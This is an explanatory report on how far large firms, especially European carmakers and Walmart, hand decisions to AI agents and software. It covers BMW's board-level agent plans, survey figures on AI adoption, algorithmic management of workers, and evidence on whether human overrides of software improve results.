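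AI is the hardest cause of the planned management cuts to demonstrate. BMW was already pursuing AI under Nedeljković's predecessor, Oliver Zipse, before the worst of the crisis. In Horváth's *Interview with Oliver Zipse, Chairman of the Board of Management*, Zipse said the goal was for AI to support every process in the foreseeable future. BMW Group's *Lead Agentic AI Orchestration (f/m/x)* (2025), a job advertisement from December, describes a central unit that was already introducing agents across functions and divisions. BMW therefore wanted agents before it announced any plan to cut a fifth of its management, and its sharp fall in profits was reason enough to make the cuts without them.

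The timing also suggests that AI agents aren't directly replacing the division heads. BMW wants to finish the management cut by mid-2027, but agents aren't due to join top-level decision-making until 2028. Those agents will arrive too late to help BMW manage without the division heads at first, though agents elsewhere in the company might help.

AI may still have influenced the size of the cut. Perhaps the management board would have settled for 10% if it had not expected agents to take work off the remaining managers. Outsiders can't tell, and even the board members may not know for certain. The best evidence would be a list of the decisions once made in each abolished function, and who or what makes them now. If agents had taken over many of those decisions, the headlines would have been right. For now, weak sales in China and high costs explain the timing well, and the wish for a simpler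 organisation explains the choice of managers as a target.

### Agents in the boardroom in 2028

*KI-Agenten sollen 2028 in BMW-Chefetage aufsteigen* (Wessling, 2026), published by the German broadcaster n-tv on 12 October 2026, reports that AI agents are to move up to BMW's executive floor in 2028. The management board still discusses the carmaker's future alone, but the company plans to involve agents at the highest level so that decisions come much faster. Above the headline, n-tv asks whether this is a bold bet or an act of desperation.

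Wessling attributes the plan to BMW in the headline and summary, without naming an executive. BMW did not mention agents at board level in its July statements or in the six points of its September plan. The company does not appear to have said publicly which decisions it means, or whether the agents would prepare papers, advise or decide.

BMW is dropping unprofitable versions of its cars, and it will no longer offer a diesel engine in the new 3 Series. There is no sign that AI was involved, but an AI agent could take part in such a decision in very different ways. It could gather the diesel's sales and costs for the board, or recommend dropping the engine and give reasons. It could prepare instructions for plants and suppliers and send them once the board approved. If allowed to act within limits, it could drop any version whose profit fell below a minimum set by the board. If it also chose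 the aims, it would decide how much profit BMW should give up to offer customers more engines.

The promise of faster decisions is consistent with all of these. Suppose a proposal takes six weeks to write and circulate, and the board then discusses it for an hour. If agents cut the six weeks to one, the decision comes five weeks sooner and the board still has its hour of discussion. Letting an agent make the decision too would save only that hour, so BMW can get almost all of the speed by using agents only for the preparation.

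In 2028, the agents seem most likely to prepare papers and give advice. In May 2026, the more independent of the two agents that BMW described was approving suppliers' replies about casting moulds. Moving from that to deciding on engines or factories within two years would be a very big step. German law also allows only people to sit on a management board, so an agent could not vote, though the members could follow its advice every time.

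Board members could miss whatever an agent's paper leaves out, just as an employee who reads only the fleet agent's summary of an email could miss details in the original. For example, a paper on the diesel might omit a warning from dealers that taxi firms would switch to another brand. A division head who knows the taxi business could point this out if asked, but BMW plans to have fewer division heads by 2028.

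## What have other carmakers and large firms handed to AI?

In December 2026 the Financial Times reported that BMW's rivals Volkswagen, Stellantis (the owner of Fiat, Peugeot and Jeep), Renault and Mercedes-Benz were also introducing AI agents to raise productivity and develop cars faster. In most of the uses these companies describe in any detail, an employee still makes the decision. But at Walmart, the American supermarket chain, software agrees terms with some suppliers without anyone at the company approving the deal.

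The carmakers mainly want to develop cars faster so they can catch up with Chinese competitors, which can bring out a new car in less than two years, according to ПРАЙМ's *FT* (2026), a Russian news agency's summary of the Financial Times report. European companies used to need about four years, according to За рулем's *Как европейские автопроизводители противостоят китайским в области ИИ*, a summary from a Russian motoring magazine. AI agents at the four companies write and check software code and do some design work, and the companies' specialists do the final check. AI also tracks parts on their way to the factory, detects delays and predicts disruptions. The newspaper drew on data from Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on AI and so benefits when they adopt it.

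The final check gives people less control when they don't have time to read all the code. If agents write 2,000 lines for a car's window controls and an engineer can carefully read 200 lines an hour, a full check takes ten hours. If the project plan allows only two, the engineer reads a fifth of the code and trusts the agents for the rest. Agents can also work around the clock, as ПРАЙМ points out, so they may write more code overnight than people can read the next day.

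Comparing the companies requires knowing which decision the software takes part in, how much of it is delegated to the software, and who signs off. It also helps to know what result the company reports and who measured it. The companies' own documents contain some of this information, but seldom all of it for the same system.

### Volkswagen

Volkswagen says its goal is "No process without AI". Volkswagen Group counted more than 1,200 AI applications when it presented its investment plan, which Futuriom's *Enterprise AI Profile* (2026) dates to September 2025. The number has since passed 1,400, according to Volkswagen Group's *Werner Tietz on the AI boost at Volkswagen*.

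In October 2026 Microsoft published a much higher figure of more than 26,000 AI agents active across the Volkswagen group, according to WinFuture's *Copilot als Rettung für VW?* (2026). Volkswagen is also giving over 330,000 employees a version of Microsoft's Copilot assistant meant for more demanding work. That is about one agent for every 13 of these employees, so many agents are probably small helpers that summarise documents or answer questions about a department's files. Neither count shows how many decisions the software makes, because a translation tool and a program that controls an oven each count as one application. Agnes Heftberger, who heads Microsoft in Germany, said the assistant would let employees speed up decisions, which suggests that employees will still make them.

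Volkswagen has set one clear limit by saying that a human will always make the final decision in "sensitive HR matters". The company does not define "sensitive", and the final decision can be a small part of the process. If 200 people apply for a job and a manager chooses from ten picked by software, a human makes the final decision, but the software has already turned down 190 people.

Volkswagen Group's *Annual Report 2025* describes two systems that are easier to judge. The first, the Lastenheftassistent ("specification assistant"), helps departments write the documents that tell developers what to deliver. It improves the wording and checks it against quality guidelines, so it recommends and the department decides. Volkswagen reports that this saves time and reduces errors, but gives no figures.

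The other system, Scorpion, analyses sales and workshop data in more than 23 markets and helps Volkswagen and its dealers decide which customers to approach and what to offer them. A dealer might learn, for example, that the owners of five-year-old cars in the area rarely come back for new brakes. Volkswagen reports "significant increases" in after-sales revenue and profit, again without figures. Revenue may have risen because cars on the road were getting older and needed more repairs. The evidence would be more convincing if Volkswagen introduced Scorpion at half the dealers in a market, chosen at random, and compared them with the others.

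Volkswagen wants virtual tests and simulations to help cut the time it takes to develop a new model from about 48 months to 36 or less. Chinese companies that need less than 24 months would still be about a year faster. In 2025, Volkswagen's technical development department began using more than 100 AI-based processes. Cole (2026), in *Volkswagen's AI Plan to Build Cars Faster*, points out that AI is entering the work of defining, testing and validating products that have to stay safe for years. If an engineer skips a physical test because a simulation predicts that the part will pass, the engineer has still made the decision, but whether it is right depends on the simulation's accuracy.

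Volkswagen plans to invest up to €1 billion in AI by 2030 and expects efficiency gains and avoided costs of up to €4 billion by 2035, or at most €400 million a year over ten years. Even in 2035, the company may find it hard to tell whether this forecast came true, because avoided costs don't appear in the accounts and someone has to estimate what Volkswagen would have spent without AI.

Meanwhile, Volkswagen is giving some of its biggest cost decisions to executives. In an interview with Volkswagen Group (2026), Karsten Schnake, the Volkswagen brand's board member for procurement, described a new Corporate Cost Committee, where purchasing, engineering, finance and sales decide on costs together at board level while a car is still a concept. Schnake also wants to cut seat variants from over 2,300 to around 100. A new centre in Prague warns the company of trouble at its suppliers, who have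 about 63,000 sites. If an important supplier is running out of money, people at Volkswagen still have to decide whether to support it or find another.

Volkswagen's clearest handovers to AI are in the factories of its subsidiary Audi. Welding leaves small drops of metal on the underside of a car body. At Audi's plant in Neckarsulm, in southern Germany, an AI system finds this spatter and marks it with light. Audi reports that a robot arm has recently taken over the strenuous job of grinding it off. A worker could ignore a mark on clean metal, but the robot presumably grinds wherever the light falls. If so, adding the robot has moved the AI system from informing a worker to acting within limits, even though the AI's own task hasn't changed. Audi gives no figures on how much spatter the system misses or how often the robot grinds clean metal.

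Audi has handed less to AI in its Neckarsulm paint shop. In January 2026 it was piloting ProcessGuardAIn, a system that monitors machine and sensor data and alerts experts to possible problems. One pilot covered the dosing of chemicals that prepare the metal for painting, and the other covered an electrically charged paint bath. Audi planned to use the system in series production from the second quarter of 2026 and later to have it recommend repairs, which an app would guide employees through step by step.

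In the same paint shop, Audi was testing an AI system that adjusts a dryer's temperature and air volume when the production line speeds up or slows down. A person could hardly approve every small adjustment in time, so to be of much use, such a system has to act without approval, within limits. Audi planned to measure the system's energy savings until summer 2026.

Volkswagen can't yet bring every successful AI application to all its factories. According to AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, 43 of the group's 114 production sites were connected to the platform Volkswagen uses to distribute such software.

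### Stellantis, Mercedes-Benz and Renault

Stellantis works with two AI suppliers on company-wide programmes, one of which is Mistral AI, a French developer of language models. Stellantis announced that the partnership would move from pilots to use across the company, starting with sales and after-sales service and extending to engineering. According to ClubAlfa's *Stellantis and Mistral AI expand collaboration to accelerate adoption of artificial intelligence*, the aim is to give sales teams information that helps them serve customers and make better decisions. This means the software would inform sales staff or make recommendations to them.

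One of the systems, according to Mistral AI, is a tool to help engineers compare parts and reuse existing ones across the company, much like the one BMW is planning. The engineer chooses the part, but may never see a lighter bracket if the tool ranks it far down the list. Mistral's technology was also being evaluated for spotting irregularities in production, which operators would then correct.

The other supplier is Microsoft. S&P Global's *Stellantis collaborates with Microsoft to accelerate AI-led strategy and digital transformation* reports that the two companies will work together for five years and develop more than 100 AI initiatives. Microsoft (2026) adds a target of reducing Stellantis's data centre footprint by 60% by 2029. Stellantis could meet this target by moving its computing to Microsoft's cloud, without handing over any decisions. It is much harder to check whether the AI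 initiatives have changed who makes decisions than whether data centres have closed.

Mercedes-Benz is introducing Microsoft's Copilot across the group, after using it in selected areas since 2024. It wants AI to support office work, decision-making and operations. It also wants to be able to deploy its own agents everywhere, for example to automate administrative or specialist processes. "Support" suggests that employees decide, but "automate" leaves that unclear, as it does in BMW's plans. Mercedes-Benz has been more specific about the agents that help its technicians diagnose faults on the production line, saying that these agents only make recommendations.

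Volkswagen, Stellantis and Mercedes-Benz all depend on Microsoft for part of their programmes. A change in Copilot's price or functions would affect all three, though this dependence does not give Microsoft a say in how they build cars.

За рулем describes the four carmakers together and attributes no particular system to Renault. It does say that agents take part in decisions about code and design, and that specialists at the company do the final check. The magazine adds that AI could shorten employees' working day and reduce production costs, but presents this as a possibility, not as a result at Renault or any other company.

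The Chinese carmakers that the Europeans are trying to catch have put a lot of AI into the cars themselves. Volcengine, the cloud business of TikTok's owner ByteDance, says its Doubao language model is in more than seven million vehicles from over 50 brands, according to Gasgoo's *Automakers' AI Deployment* (2026). Drivers can talk to the model, but a carmaker could install it in every car and still leave purchasing, scheduling and staffing entirely to people. Volkswagen is also fitting AI agents to some of its cars in China, and these agents play no part in running the company.

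### Walmart's negotiations with suppliers

Walmart has more than 100,000 suppliers, too many for its buyers to negotiate properly with each one. Harvard Business Review's *How Walmart Automated Supplier Negotiations* reports that about 20% of them had signed standard terms, often without any negotiation. Hiring more buyers to negotiate with these suppliers would have cost Walmart more than it gained. The software that Walmart brought in to negotiate with them was often doing work that nobody had been doing.

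The software comes from Pactum, whose co-founder Martin Rand studied negotiation at Harvard Business School. Fortune (2021) named Walmart and Wesco, a distributor of electrical equipment, among its customers. A supplier's representative exchanges text messages with the program. One of Rand's teachers, the former FBI negotiator Chris Voss, advises against splitting the difference because both sides may be dissatisfied. A program can instead search for terms that help one side more than they hurt the other.

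Take an invented retailer that buys $1 million worth of shopping trolleys a year from one supplier and pays after 30 days. It could value a new offer as follows:

V = S × (d + r × t / 365)

Here S is yearly spending, d is the discount, t is the number of extra days before the retailer pays, and r is the yearly interest rate the retailer uses to value keeping its money longer. If r is 6%, a discount of 1% is worth $10,000, and paying after 90 days instead of 30 is worth about $9,900. The retailer gains almost the same either way, so the software can let the supplier choose. A supplier that borrows at 12% would lose about $19,700 by waiting and will prefer to give the discount, while one that borrows at 3% would lose only about $4,900 and will prefer to wait.

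The retailer also needs to set a minimum value for the offers the software may accept, such as $8,000. If the supplier proposes a 0.5% discount and payment after 45 days, the offer is worth about $7,500, so the software has to suggest other terms or pass the case to a buyer. If the finance department had set r at 8%, the same offer would be worth about $8,300 and the software would accept it. Like the cost chosen for a missing part in the ordering formula, the value chosen for r determines the outcome of many later cases.

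Real systems negotiate more terms, but the division of labour is similar. According to Pactum's *Capture savings*, customers set the rules, the thresholds and the conditions for involving a person before negotiations start. They can vary the limits by region or type of goods, and anything outside the limits goes to their staff.

Walmart's Canadian business began testing the software in January 2021. ProcureCon, which organises conferences for purchasing managers, describes the pilot based on the Harvard Business Review article. The three-month pilot involved 89 suppliers, five buyers, and staff from the finance, treasury and legal departments. The software negotiated over goods and services that Walmart uses but does not sell, such as shopping trolleys and vehicle services. It reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers, against a target of 20%. ProcureCon takes this as a share of the 100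 suppliers that Walmart invited, which would mean 64 deals, but it would mean 57 if it is a share of the 89 that took part.

The pilot showed that suppliers would make deals with a program, which was not obvious in early 2021. It gave less evidence about whether the deals were good. A program can reach agreement with nearly everyone if its limits are generous enough, so judging the 64% agreement rate also requires knowing what Walmart gained from each deal.

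Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors* gives some results from 2023. The chatbot closed deals in days instead of weeks, and about 75% of suppliers preferred it to a human negotiator. Pactum said its software had helped Walmart negotiate with 2,000 suppliers at the same time and saved the company an average of 3%. Pactum sells the software, so it has an interest in a high figure. Where nobody had negotiated with the suppliers before, the saving shows only that negotiating is better than not negotiating. A good human buyer might have saved more than 3%, though perhaps not enough to cover the buyer's salary.

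Since the pilot, Walmart has begun letting software agree replenishment terms for low-margin items it buys often, without a person approving the deal. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations*, from MIT CTL, a logistics research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, lists Walmart among the companies whose systems negotiate from start to finish within limits. Replenishment terms can affect what is on the shelves, whereas in the pilot Walmart risked, at worst, overpaying for shopping trolleys.

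Such items are a sensible place to start because each deal is small and Walmart soon has to order again, so it can correct a bad deal in the next round. But low margins make mistakes expensive until then. If Walmart earns two cents on an item that sells for a dollar, paying one cent too much halves its profit. The risk also grows with the number of negotiations. A limit that is wrong by $1,000 per supplier would cost $2 million across 2,000 suppliers, possibly before anyone had read a contract.

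The shipping company Maersk uses software to negotiate with suppliers, but a human expert approves the final agreement, so the company can close only as many deals as its experts have time to read. The software got better prices after more rounds of negotiation with the same supplier, according to MIT CTL. Vodafone and Deutsche Telekom used partly autonomous systems for maintenance and operations contracts.

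### The uses compared

Software acts without case-by-case approval in the weld-spatter and replenishment examples, and probably in the dryer test. Mistakes in these examples are usually small, and the company can measure the result in scratches, dollars or kilowatt-hours. People make the final decision where a mistake could go unnoticed for years, as in the code for a car's brakes. This pattern is based on cases that companies chose to publicise. It could change as the carmakers' agents improve.

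| Decision | Level of delegation | Who signs off | Reported result | Who measured it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen: how to word a specification | Recommends | The department | Less time, fewer errors; no figures | Volkswagen | Regular use |
| Volkswagen: which customers to approach about servicing | Informs or recommends | Probably sales staff | Higher revenue and profit; no figures | Volkswagen | Regular use |
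| Audi: where to grind off weld spatter | Probably acts within limits | Nobody for each car | None given | – | Regular use |
| Audi: how to respond to a paint-shop fault | Informs | Audi's experts | None given | – | Piloted |
| Audi: how to set the paint dryer | Probably acts within limits | Probably nobody for each change | Energy savings not yet known | Audi | Piloted |
| Stellantis: which existing part to use | Recommends | The engineer | Not known | – | Planned |
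| Stellantis: how to respond to a production irregularity | Informs | The operator | Not known | – | Piloted |
| Mercedes-Benz: administrative and specialist processes | Not known | Not known | Not known | – | Planned |
| Renault: details of code and design | Recommends or acts after approval | Renault's specialists | Not known | – | Piloted or in regular use |
| Maersk: terms with suppliers | Acts after approval | A human expert | Better prices after more rounds | Not known | Regular use |
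| Walmart: replenishment terms for low-margin items | Acts within limits | Nobody for each deal | 3% saved in earlier negotiations | Pactum | Regular use |

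## How common is decision-making by AI in large firms?

Around two in five large American firms use AI, but nobody knows how many decisions they leave to it. This is because statistical offices ask firms whether they use AI and consultancies ask executives whether they use agents, and neither answer shows whether a person still has to approve what the software proposes. Even the share of firms that use AI is uncertain. Surveys from late 2025 and 2026 put it between about a fifth and nine tenths, depending on whom the researchers asked and what they counted.

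### Official figures on AI use

Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. Between 21 September and 4 October 2026, 24.6% had used it, up from 17.3% in November 2025, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. Larger firms use AI more. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts the Bureau's figures up to 22 October and reports 40.7% for firms with at least 250 employees, 33.5% for those with 100 to 249 and 23.8% for those with 20 to 49.

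Willison averaged six surveys to get these rates, which is sensible because each survey includes few large firms. The Bureau contacts 200,000 businesses at a time and gets about 20,000 replies. Only roughly 440 of those come from firms with 250 or more employees, based on the 2.2% share reported in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve (Allen, 2026).

The top group is also very broad, ranging from a parts supplier with 250 employees to a company the size of BMW, so the rate for the very largest firms may be well above 40.7%. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found rates of 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, finance and professional services in the winter of 2025–26, but these industries consist mostly of office work.

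American manufacturers are further behind. Until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". When it widened the question to any business function, the rate for manufacturing rose by 7.5 percentage points (159%), from just under 5% to just over 12%. This was the largest relative increase among the five industries that Allen compared. Many manufacturers apparently use AI to write emails or advertisements but not to make things.

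An older survey of American factories gives a higher figure. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, used answers from about 28,500 plants and found that 22.8% had some AI in 2021. Plants had to take part, and the Census Bureau designed the questionnaire for this purpose, so it may have picked up uses that a single general question misses. A company with ten factories could appear ten times. The rate was far lower when McElheran and colleagues accounted for how intensively each plant used AI.

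In the European Union, 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% in 2024, and the most common use was analysing written language. The Brussels Times' *One-fifth of EU businesses use AI technologies* reports these findings from Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. Eurostat's 2026 report still uses the 2025 data, according to Gruppo TIM's *The use of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies in the European Union* (2026). *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that in 2025 Eurostat added the generation of images, video and audio to the list of AI technologies it asks about, so the longer list may account for part of the rise.

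*EU AI adoption by enterprise size*, from the vendor Inzonex, reports that 41.2% of large EU firms (250 or more employees) used AI in 2024. The same vendor's *State of AI Adoption in European Manufacturing 2026* (2026) puts the rate among EU manufacturers at 17.3%. It dates that figure to 2024, which would put manufacturers above that year's average for all industries, but the figure may be from 2025, which would put them below the average. Among manufacturers that used AI, 30.4% used it for marketing and sales and 27.1% for administration or management, which fits the American evidence that much of the AI is used in the office.

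Within the EU, the share of firms using AI ranges from 5.2% in Romania to 42% in Denmark. National statistical offices use harmonised surveys, so much of this gap is probably real. But more than 40% of EU firms in information and communication use AI, so a country with many software companies will have a higher rate even if its factories are no more advanced.

Comparisons between Europe and the United States are less reliable. Eurostat leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, while about 57% of American firms have fewer than five. Eurostat also gives firms a list of technologies, which may remind them of uses they would otherwise forget. So large European firms weren't necessarily two years ahead, even though their rate in 2024 was about the same as that of large American firms in the autumn of 2026.

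### Why executives report more AI

Surveys of executives produce much higher rates of AI use than official statistics. In November 2025 the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta asked senior leaders at American firms about AI, and the firms that used it employed 78% of the workforce. At about the same time the Census Bureau found a rate of 18%.

The two institutions count differently. Firms with fewer than 50 employees make up 95% of American firms but employ about 27% of workers, while firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% and employ 56%. If 24% of firms with fewer than 50 employees use AI, and larger firms use it at the rates on Willison's chart, about 24% of all firms use AI but about 35% of employees work at one that does.

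Allen thinks the biggest reason for the gap between 18% and 78% is that the surveys use different samples and units of analysis. But in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, Census Bureau researchers weighted their data by employment, and the rate rose only from 18% to 32%. That closes 14 of the 60 points, so most of the gap probably has other causes. Allen also suggests that executives may feel pressure to report AI as a sign of efficiency, and that firms may think the Census Bureau is asking only about substantial use. Another 10% or 11% of the Bureau's respondents don't know whether their firm uses AI.

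Executives may also report that their firm uses AI when it uses very little. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* and found that 69% of the firms used AI. The executives themselves used it for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

The consultancy McKinsey reports one of the highest rates of AI use. In its survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, nearly nine in ten worked for an organisation that regularly used AI in at least one business function. This is a share of respondents, several of whom could work for the same large company.

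| Who answered | When | Share using AI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU firms with at least 10 employees | 2025 | 20% | The Brussels Times |
| US firms of any size with employees | September–October 2026 | 24.6% | Kent Applied |
| US firms with at least 250 employees | Average of six surveys to October 2026 | 40.7% | Willison |
| Executives in four countries | Published 2026 | 69% | Yotzov and colleagues |
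| US executives, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 | 78% | Allen |
| McKinsey's respondents in 97 countries | May–June 2026 | Nearly 90% | *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* |

### Software that manages workers

Official figures on AI use don't show whether a firm uses software to direct its own staff. Algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, evaluate, reward or discipline workers, is far more common than those figures might suggest. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) is a study for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It uses a 2024 survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers at firms with at least 20 employees in France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Spain and the United States.

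The managers said which of 15 tools their firms provided. Four of the tools instruct workers by setting schedules, allocating activities, assigning clients or explaining tasks. Seven monitor whether work gets done, working time, speed, conversations and emails, location, fatigue, and health and safety. The other four evaluate workers by setting targets, rewarding good performance, punishing poor performance or keeping a leaderboard. OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* gives the share of firms with at least one tool of each kind:

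| | Any tool | Instructing | Monitoring | Evaluating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Average of the four European countries | 79% | 69% | 67% | 35% |
| Japan | 40% | 25% | 32% | 11% |

The four European countries range from 76% in Italy to 81% in France. American firms also tend to use more tools. In the United States, 76% of managers said their firm provided at least ten of the 15. European firms most often had between three and five, and Japanese firms that had any usually had just one.

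American managers would almost certainly have reported less than 90% if the tools had to contain AI. The OECD's definition includes software that only collects data about workers, so an electronic time clock might count. It also covers both full and partial automation, so a firm counts the same whether its software drafts a rota for a manager to approve or sends it straight to the staff.

Firms were more cautious where a mistake could do a worker serious harm. Across the six countries, 23% of firms had a tool for rewarding good performance, but only 14% had one for punishing poor performance. European firms were less likely to monitor workers' conversations, health or location than their working time. In the United States, by contrast, 55% of firms monitored workers' conversations, according to TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD.

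Of the managers who used these tools, 60% said their decisions had improved, because they had more information, decided faster and had more freedom to decide. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, while those in Europe and Japan were more likely to see no effect or an increase. But the managers were judging their own decisions, and someone who decides faster with more data may feel more confident without being right more often. The OECD did not survey the workers whose shifts and targets these managers set.

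Nearly two thirds of the managers who used the tools also had at least one worry. The most common, at 28%, was that nobody could say who was accountable for a wrong decision. 27% could not follow the software's reasoning, and the same share thought it did not protect workers' health well enough. These answers are worrying because managers are supposed to supervise the software. If it cuts a warehouse worker's hours by mistake, a manager who can't follow its reasoning will struggle to spot the error.

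Nearly 90% of managers said their firm had at least one safeguard, such as guidelines, audits or a complaints channel, and almost two thirds of firms consulted workers or their representatives. The OECD says researchers still need to find out how well such measures work. Managers at firms without the tools most often gave cost as the reason for not using them. Staff resistance came second everywhere except the United States, where managers more often mentioned a lack of skills.

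### The claim that 35% of carmakers use agents

*Sztuczna inteligencja w motoryzacji. AI przyspiesza rozwój samochodów* (CEO Magazyn Polska, 1 December 2026) reports that 35% of carmakers and suppliers already use AI agents, and that the leaders are raising their engineers' productivity by 19%. The figures very probably come from Capgemini, a French consultancy and technology services company, which surveyed 800 automotive executives in 12 countries in North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific. Capgemini's press release, *68% des entreprises automobiles utilisent ou expérimentent l'IA agentique* (12 October 2026), states that 33% of companies use agents and 35% are testing them.

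If the Polish magazine relied on this survey, it seems to have confused the share of companies testing agents with the share using them, though the two differ by only two points. A larger problem is that Capgemini asked about product development, meaning designing and engineering cars. A company could use agents to check drawings for a new bumper and still leave every decision in its factories and purchasing department to people.

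The 19% rise in productivity comes from the companies that report getting the most value from AI. They credit it, along with development cycles that are 17% shorter, to AI in general, not just agents. Capgemini picked out these companies because AI had worked well for them, so their gains are weak evidence of what a typical carmaker can expect. LeMagIT's *IA agentique dans l'automobile* (2026) notes that only a few of the companies surveyed had notable gains.

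Capgemini sells consulting and engineering services to carmakers, so it benefits if they think they are falling behind. Its engineering arm surveyed another 200 automotive leaders and described their organisations as struggling to adopt new technologies such as AI at scale (Capgemini, 2026). The less flattering results of the larger survey could also help it sell advice. Only 5% of the companies said they had fully mature AI governance, and executives' confidence in agents was 59% for research and design but 40% for development, where mistakes affect safety more directly.

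Other companies that sell AI products or advice report different figures. ServiceNow, whose software includes AI agents, found that 18% of carmakers used agentic AI in 2025. The consultancy PwC put the share of automotive companies using "AI and advanced technology" at 47% in *AI adoption across automotive value chain to surge* (2026), but that category is much wider than agents. The industry may also have moved quickly between 2025 and 2026, or the surveys may have reached different kinds of company. A company that uses agents may have only one, in a single team. In Capgemini's cross-industry survey for *Trust and human-AI collaboration set to define the next era* (2025), only 2% of organisations had fully scaled up their use of agents.

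### One firm, several answers

A hypothetical brake manufacturer has ten departments. Eight use AI in some form, including a sales team that uses it to translate emails. Three of those eight use agents. In software development and customer service, an employee approves everything the agents produce. In purchasing, an agent prepares 50,000 orders a year. It sends the 40,000 orders below €500, worth €8 million in total, without approval. A buyer has to approve the other 10,000, which are worth €192 million.

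A survey of firms would count this company as using both AI and agents, but only 80% of its departments use AI, 30% use agents and 10% let AI decide anything without approval. In purchasing, the agent decides on 80% of the orders, which account for 4% of the spending. The chief executive could truthfully tell shareholders that AI makes most purchasing decisions, and tell the works council that people control 96% of the spending.

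The 96% also assumes that the buyers really check the large orders instead of approving them at a glance.

### What nobody counts

None of these surveys establishes what share of decisions takes effect without sign-off, how often people override the software, or how long they spend on each approval. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) argues that adoption figures can't show how far agents have taken over work in firms. For that, researchers would need evidence on delegated tasks, decision rights, audit logs and the means of overriding the software.

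Among statistical offices, the Census Bureau has come closest to measuring this. Of the American firms that used AI, 66% used it only to augment tasks, meaning to help workers do them. Since 18% of firms used AI at the time, at most about 6% of all firms used it for anything more. But a worker whose task is augmented may still have very little say in the decision, as when a buyer accepts every supplier an AI system recommends. Eurostat has a category for AI that automates workflows or helps with decisions, according to AIGazine, but it combines software that acts with software that advises.

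The closest figure to a rate of human approval comes from a 2026 survey of large enterprises by Dynatrace, which sells software for monitoring computer systems. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) reports that people in the survey verified 69% of the decisions that agents made. The share made without prior approval could be higher than the remaining 31%, because people can verify a decision after it has taken effect, when it may be too late to stop it. Executives who answer such surveys may also estimate the share without checking any logs. About half of the agent projects were still at the trial stage, and companies may check less once they trust the software.

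Some companies may not know how often their AI agents make decisions without approval. The consultancy Deloitte surveyed 3,235 senior leaders in 24 countries, and only 21% of companies had a mature system for governing their agents, according to *Context Engineering* (2026). Without clear rules on which decisions need approval, a company can't easily count those made without it.

In their published documents, companies warn about decision-making by AI but rarely give numbers. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a paper on how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, includes delegating key decisions to AI among those risks and quotes companies on the subject. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, acknowledged that its AI could send emails that a sales manager had not reviewed or approved. Investors would learn more if Salesforce also reported how many such emails its customers'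 systems send, and how many a manager would have stopped.

If staff rarely override an AI's proposals, the proposals may be good or the staff may be checking them carelessly. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes a way to tell which is true for the most consequential decisions at companies that develop AI. The company would plant deliberately flawed proposals among the real ones and count how many its staff override.

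Suppose the brake company's buyers change 100 of the 10,000 real orders that need approval, and the company also plants 50 bad ones. If the buyers stop 45 of the planted orders, they catch about 90% of mistakes, so the company can estimate that about 111 real orders were bad and 11 of those got through. If they stop only five, the estimate from the same 100 changes rises to about 1,000 bad orders, of which 900 went to suppliers. These estimates assume that the buyers changed only bad orders and that the planted mistakes are about as hard to spot as the agent's own. Someone also has to intercept any planted orders the buyers approve, or the company will pay for them.

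## Do companies do better when AI decides?

Companies have often earned more when managers could not overrule the software on small decisions that recur thousands of times, such as which parts to stock. American factories that used more AI were less productive at first, but those that survived tended to grow faster later. AI agents running whole businesses have so far made little or no profit.

A company has an incentive to delegate decisions to software whenever checking them costs more than it saves. The brake manufacturer's buyers check 10,000 large orders a year and change 100 of them. Suppose each check costs €2 of a buyer's time, correcting a mistake saves €600, and spoiling a good order costs €400. If 70 of the 100 changes are right, they save €42,000 and the other 30 cost €12,000. After €20,000 for the checks, the company is €10,000 better off. If only 50 are right, it loses €10,000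 a year and would do better to send every order as the agent wrote it.

This calculation leaves out rare disasters. A buyer who stops a €1 million mistake once every 50 years would save an average of €20,000 a year, enough to justify the checks even when half the changes are wrong. But the company could go decades without such a mistake and conclude that the buyers were a waste of money. Competition adds to the pressure to drop the checks, because a rival that does so lowers its costs immediately and may never face the disaster.

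### When managers overrule the software

Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha tested the value of overriding software that recommended what to stock at a retailer of replacement car parts. George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021) describes a randomised controlled trial involving the corporate buyers responsible for stocking. Randomisation matters because buyers who choose freely which recommendations to change may mostly pick the hardest cases, which would make their results look poor even if they had helped.

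Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, found that buyers' overrides of the software reduced profitability by 5.77%. But overrides raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, and lowered them on products whose sales had levelled off or begun to fall. The software relied on past sales, and a new part has few. A buyer might know that the warranty on a popular car is about to run out, so independent garages will soon want water pumps for it. With a wiper blade that has sold steadily for eight years, the sales figures already reflect most of what the buyer knows.

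A company that looks only at the average effect can therefore choose the wrong policy. Suppose older products bring in 80% of a retailer's profit and overrides lower that profit by 8%, while growing products bring in the other 20% and overrides raise that profit by 3%. Overall, overrides lower profit by 5.8%. Banning them would avoid that loss, but banning them only for older products would also add 0.6%. Buyers can also pass on what they know by correcting the forecast that goes into the ordering formula, rather than overriding the result.

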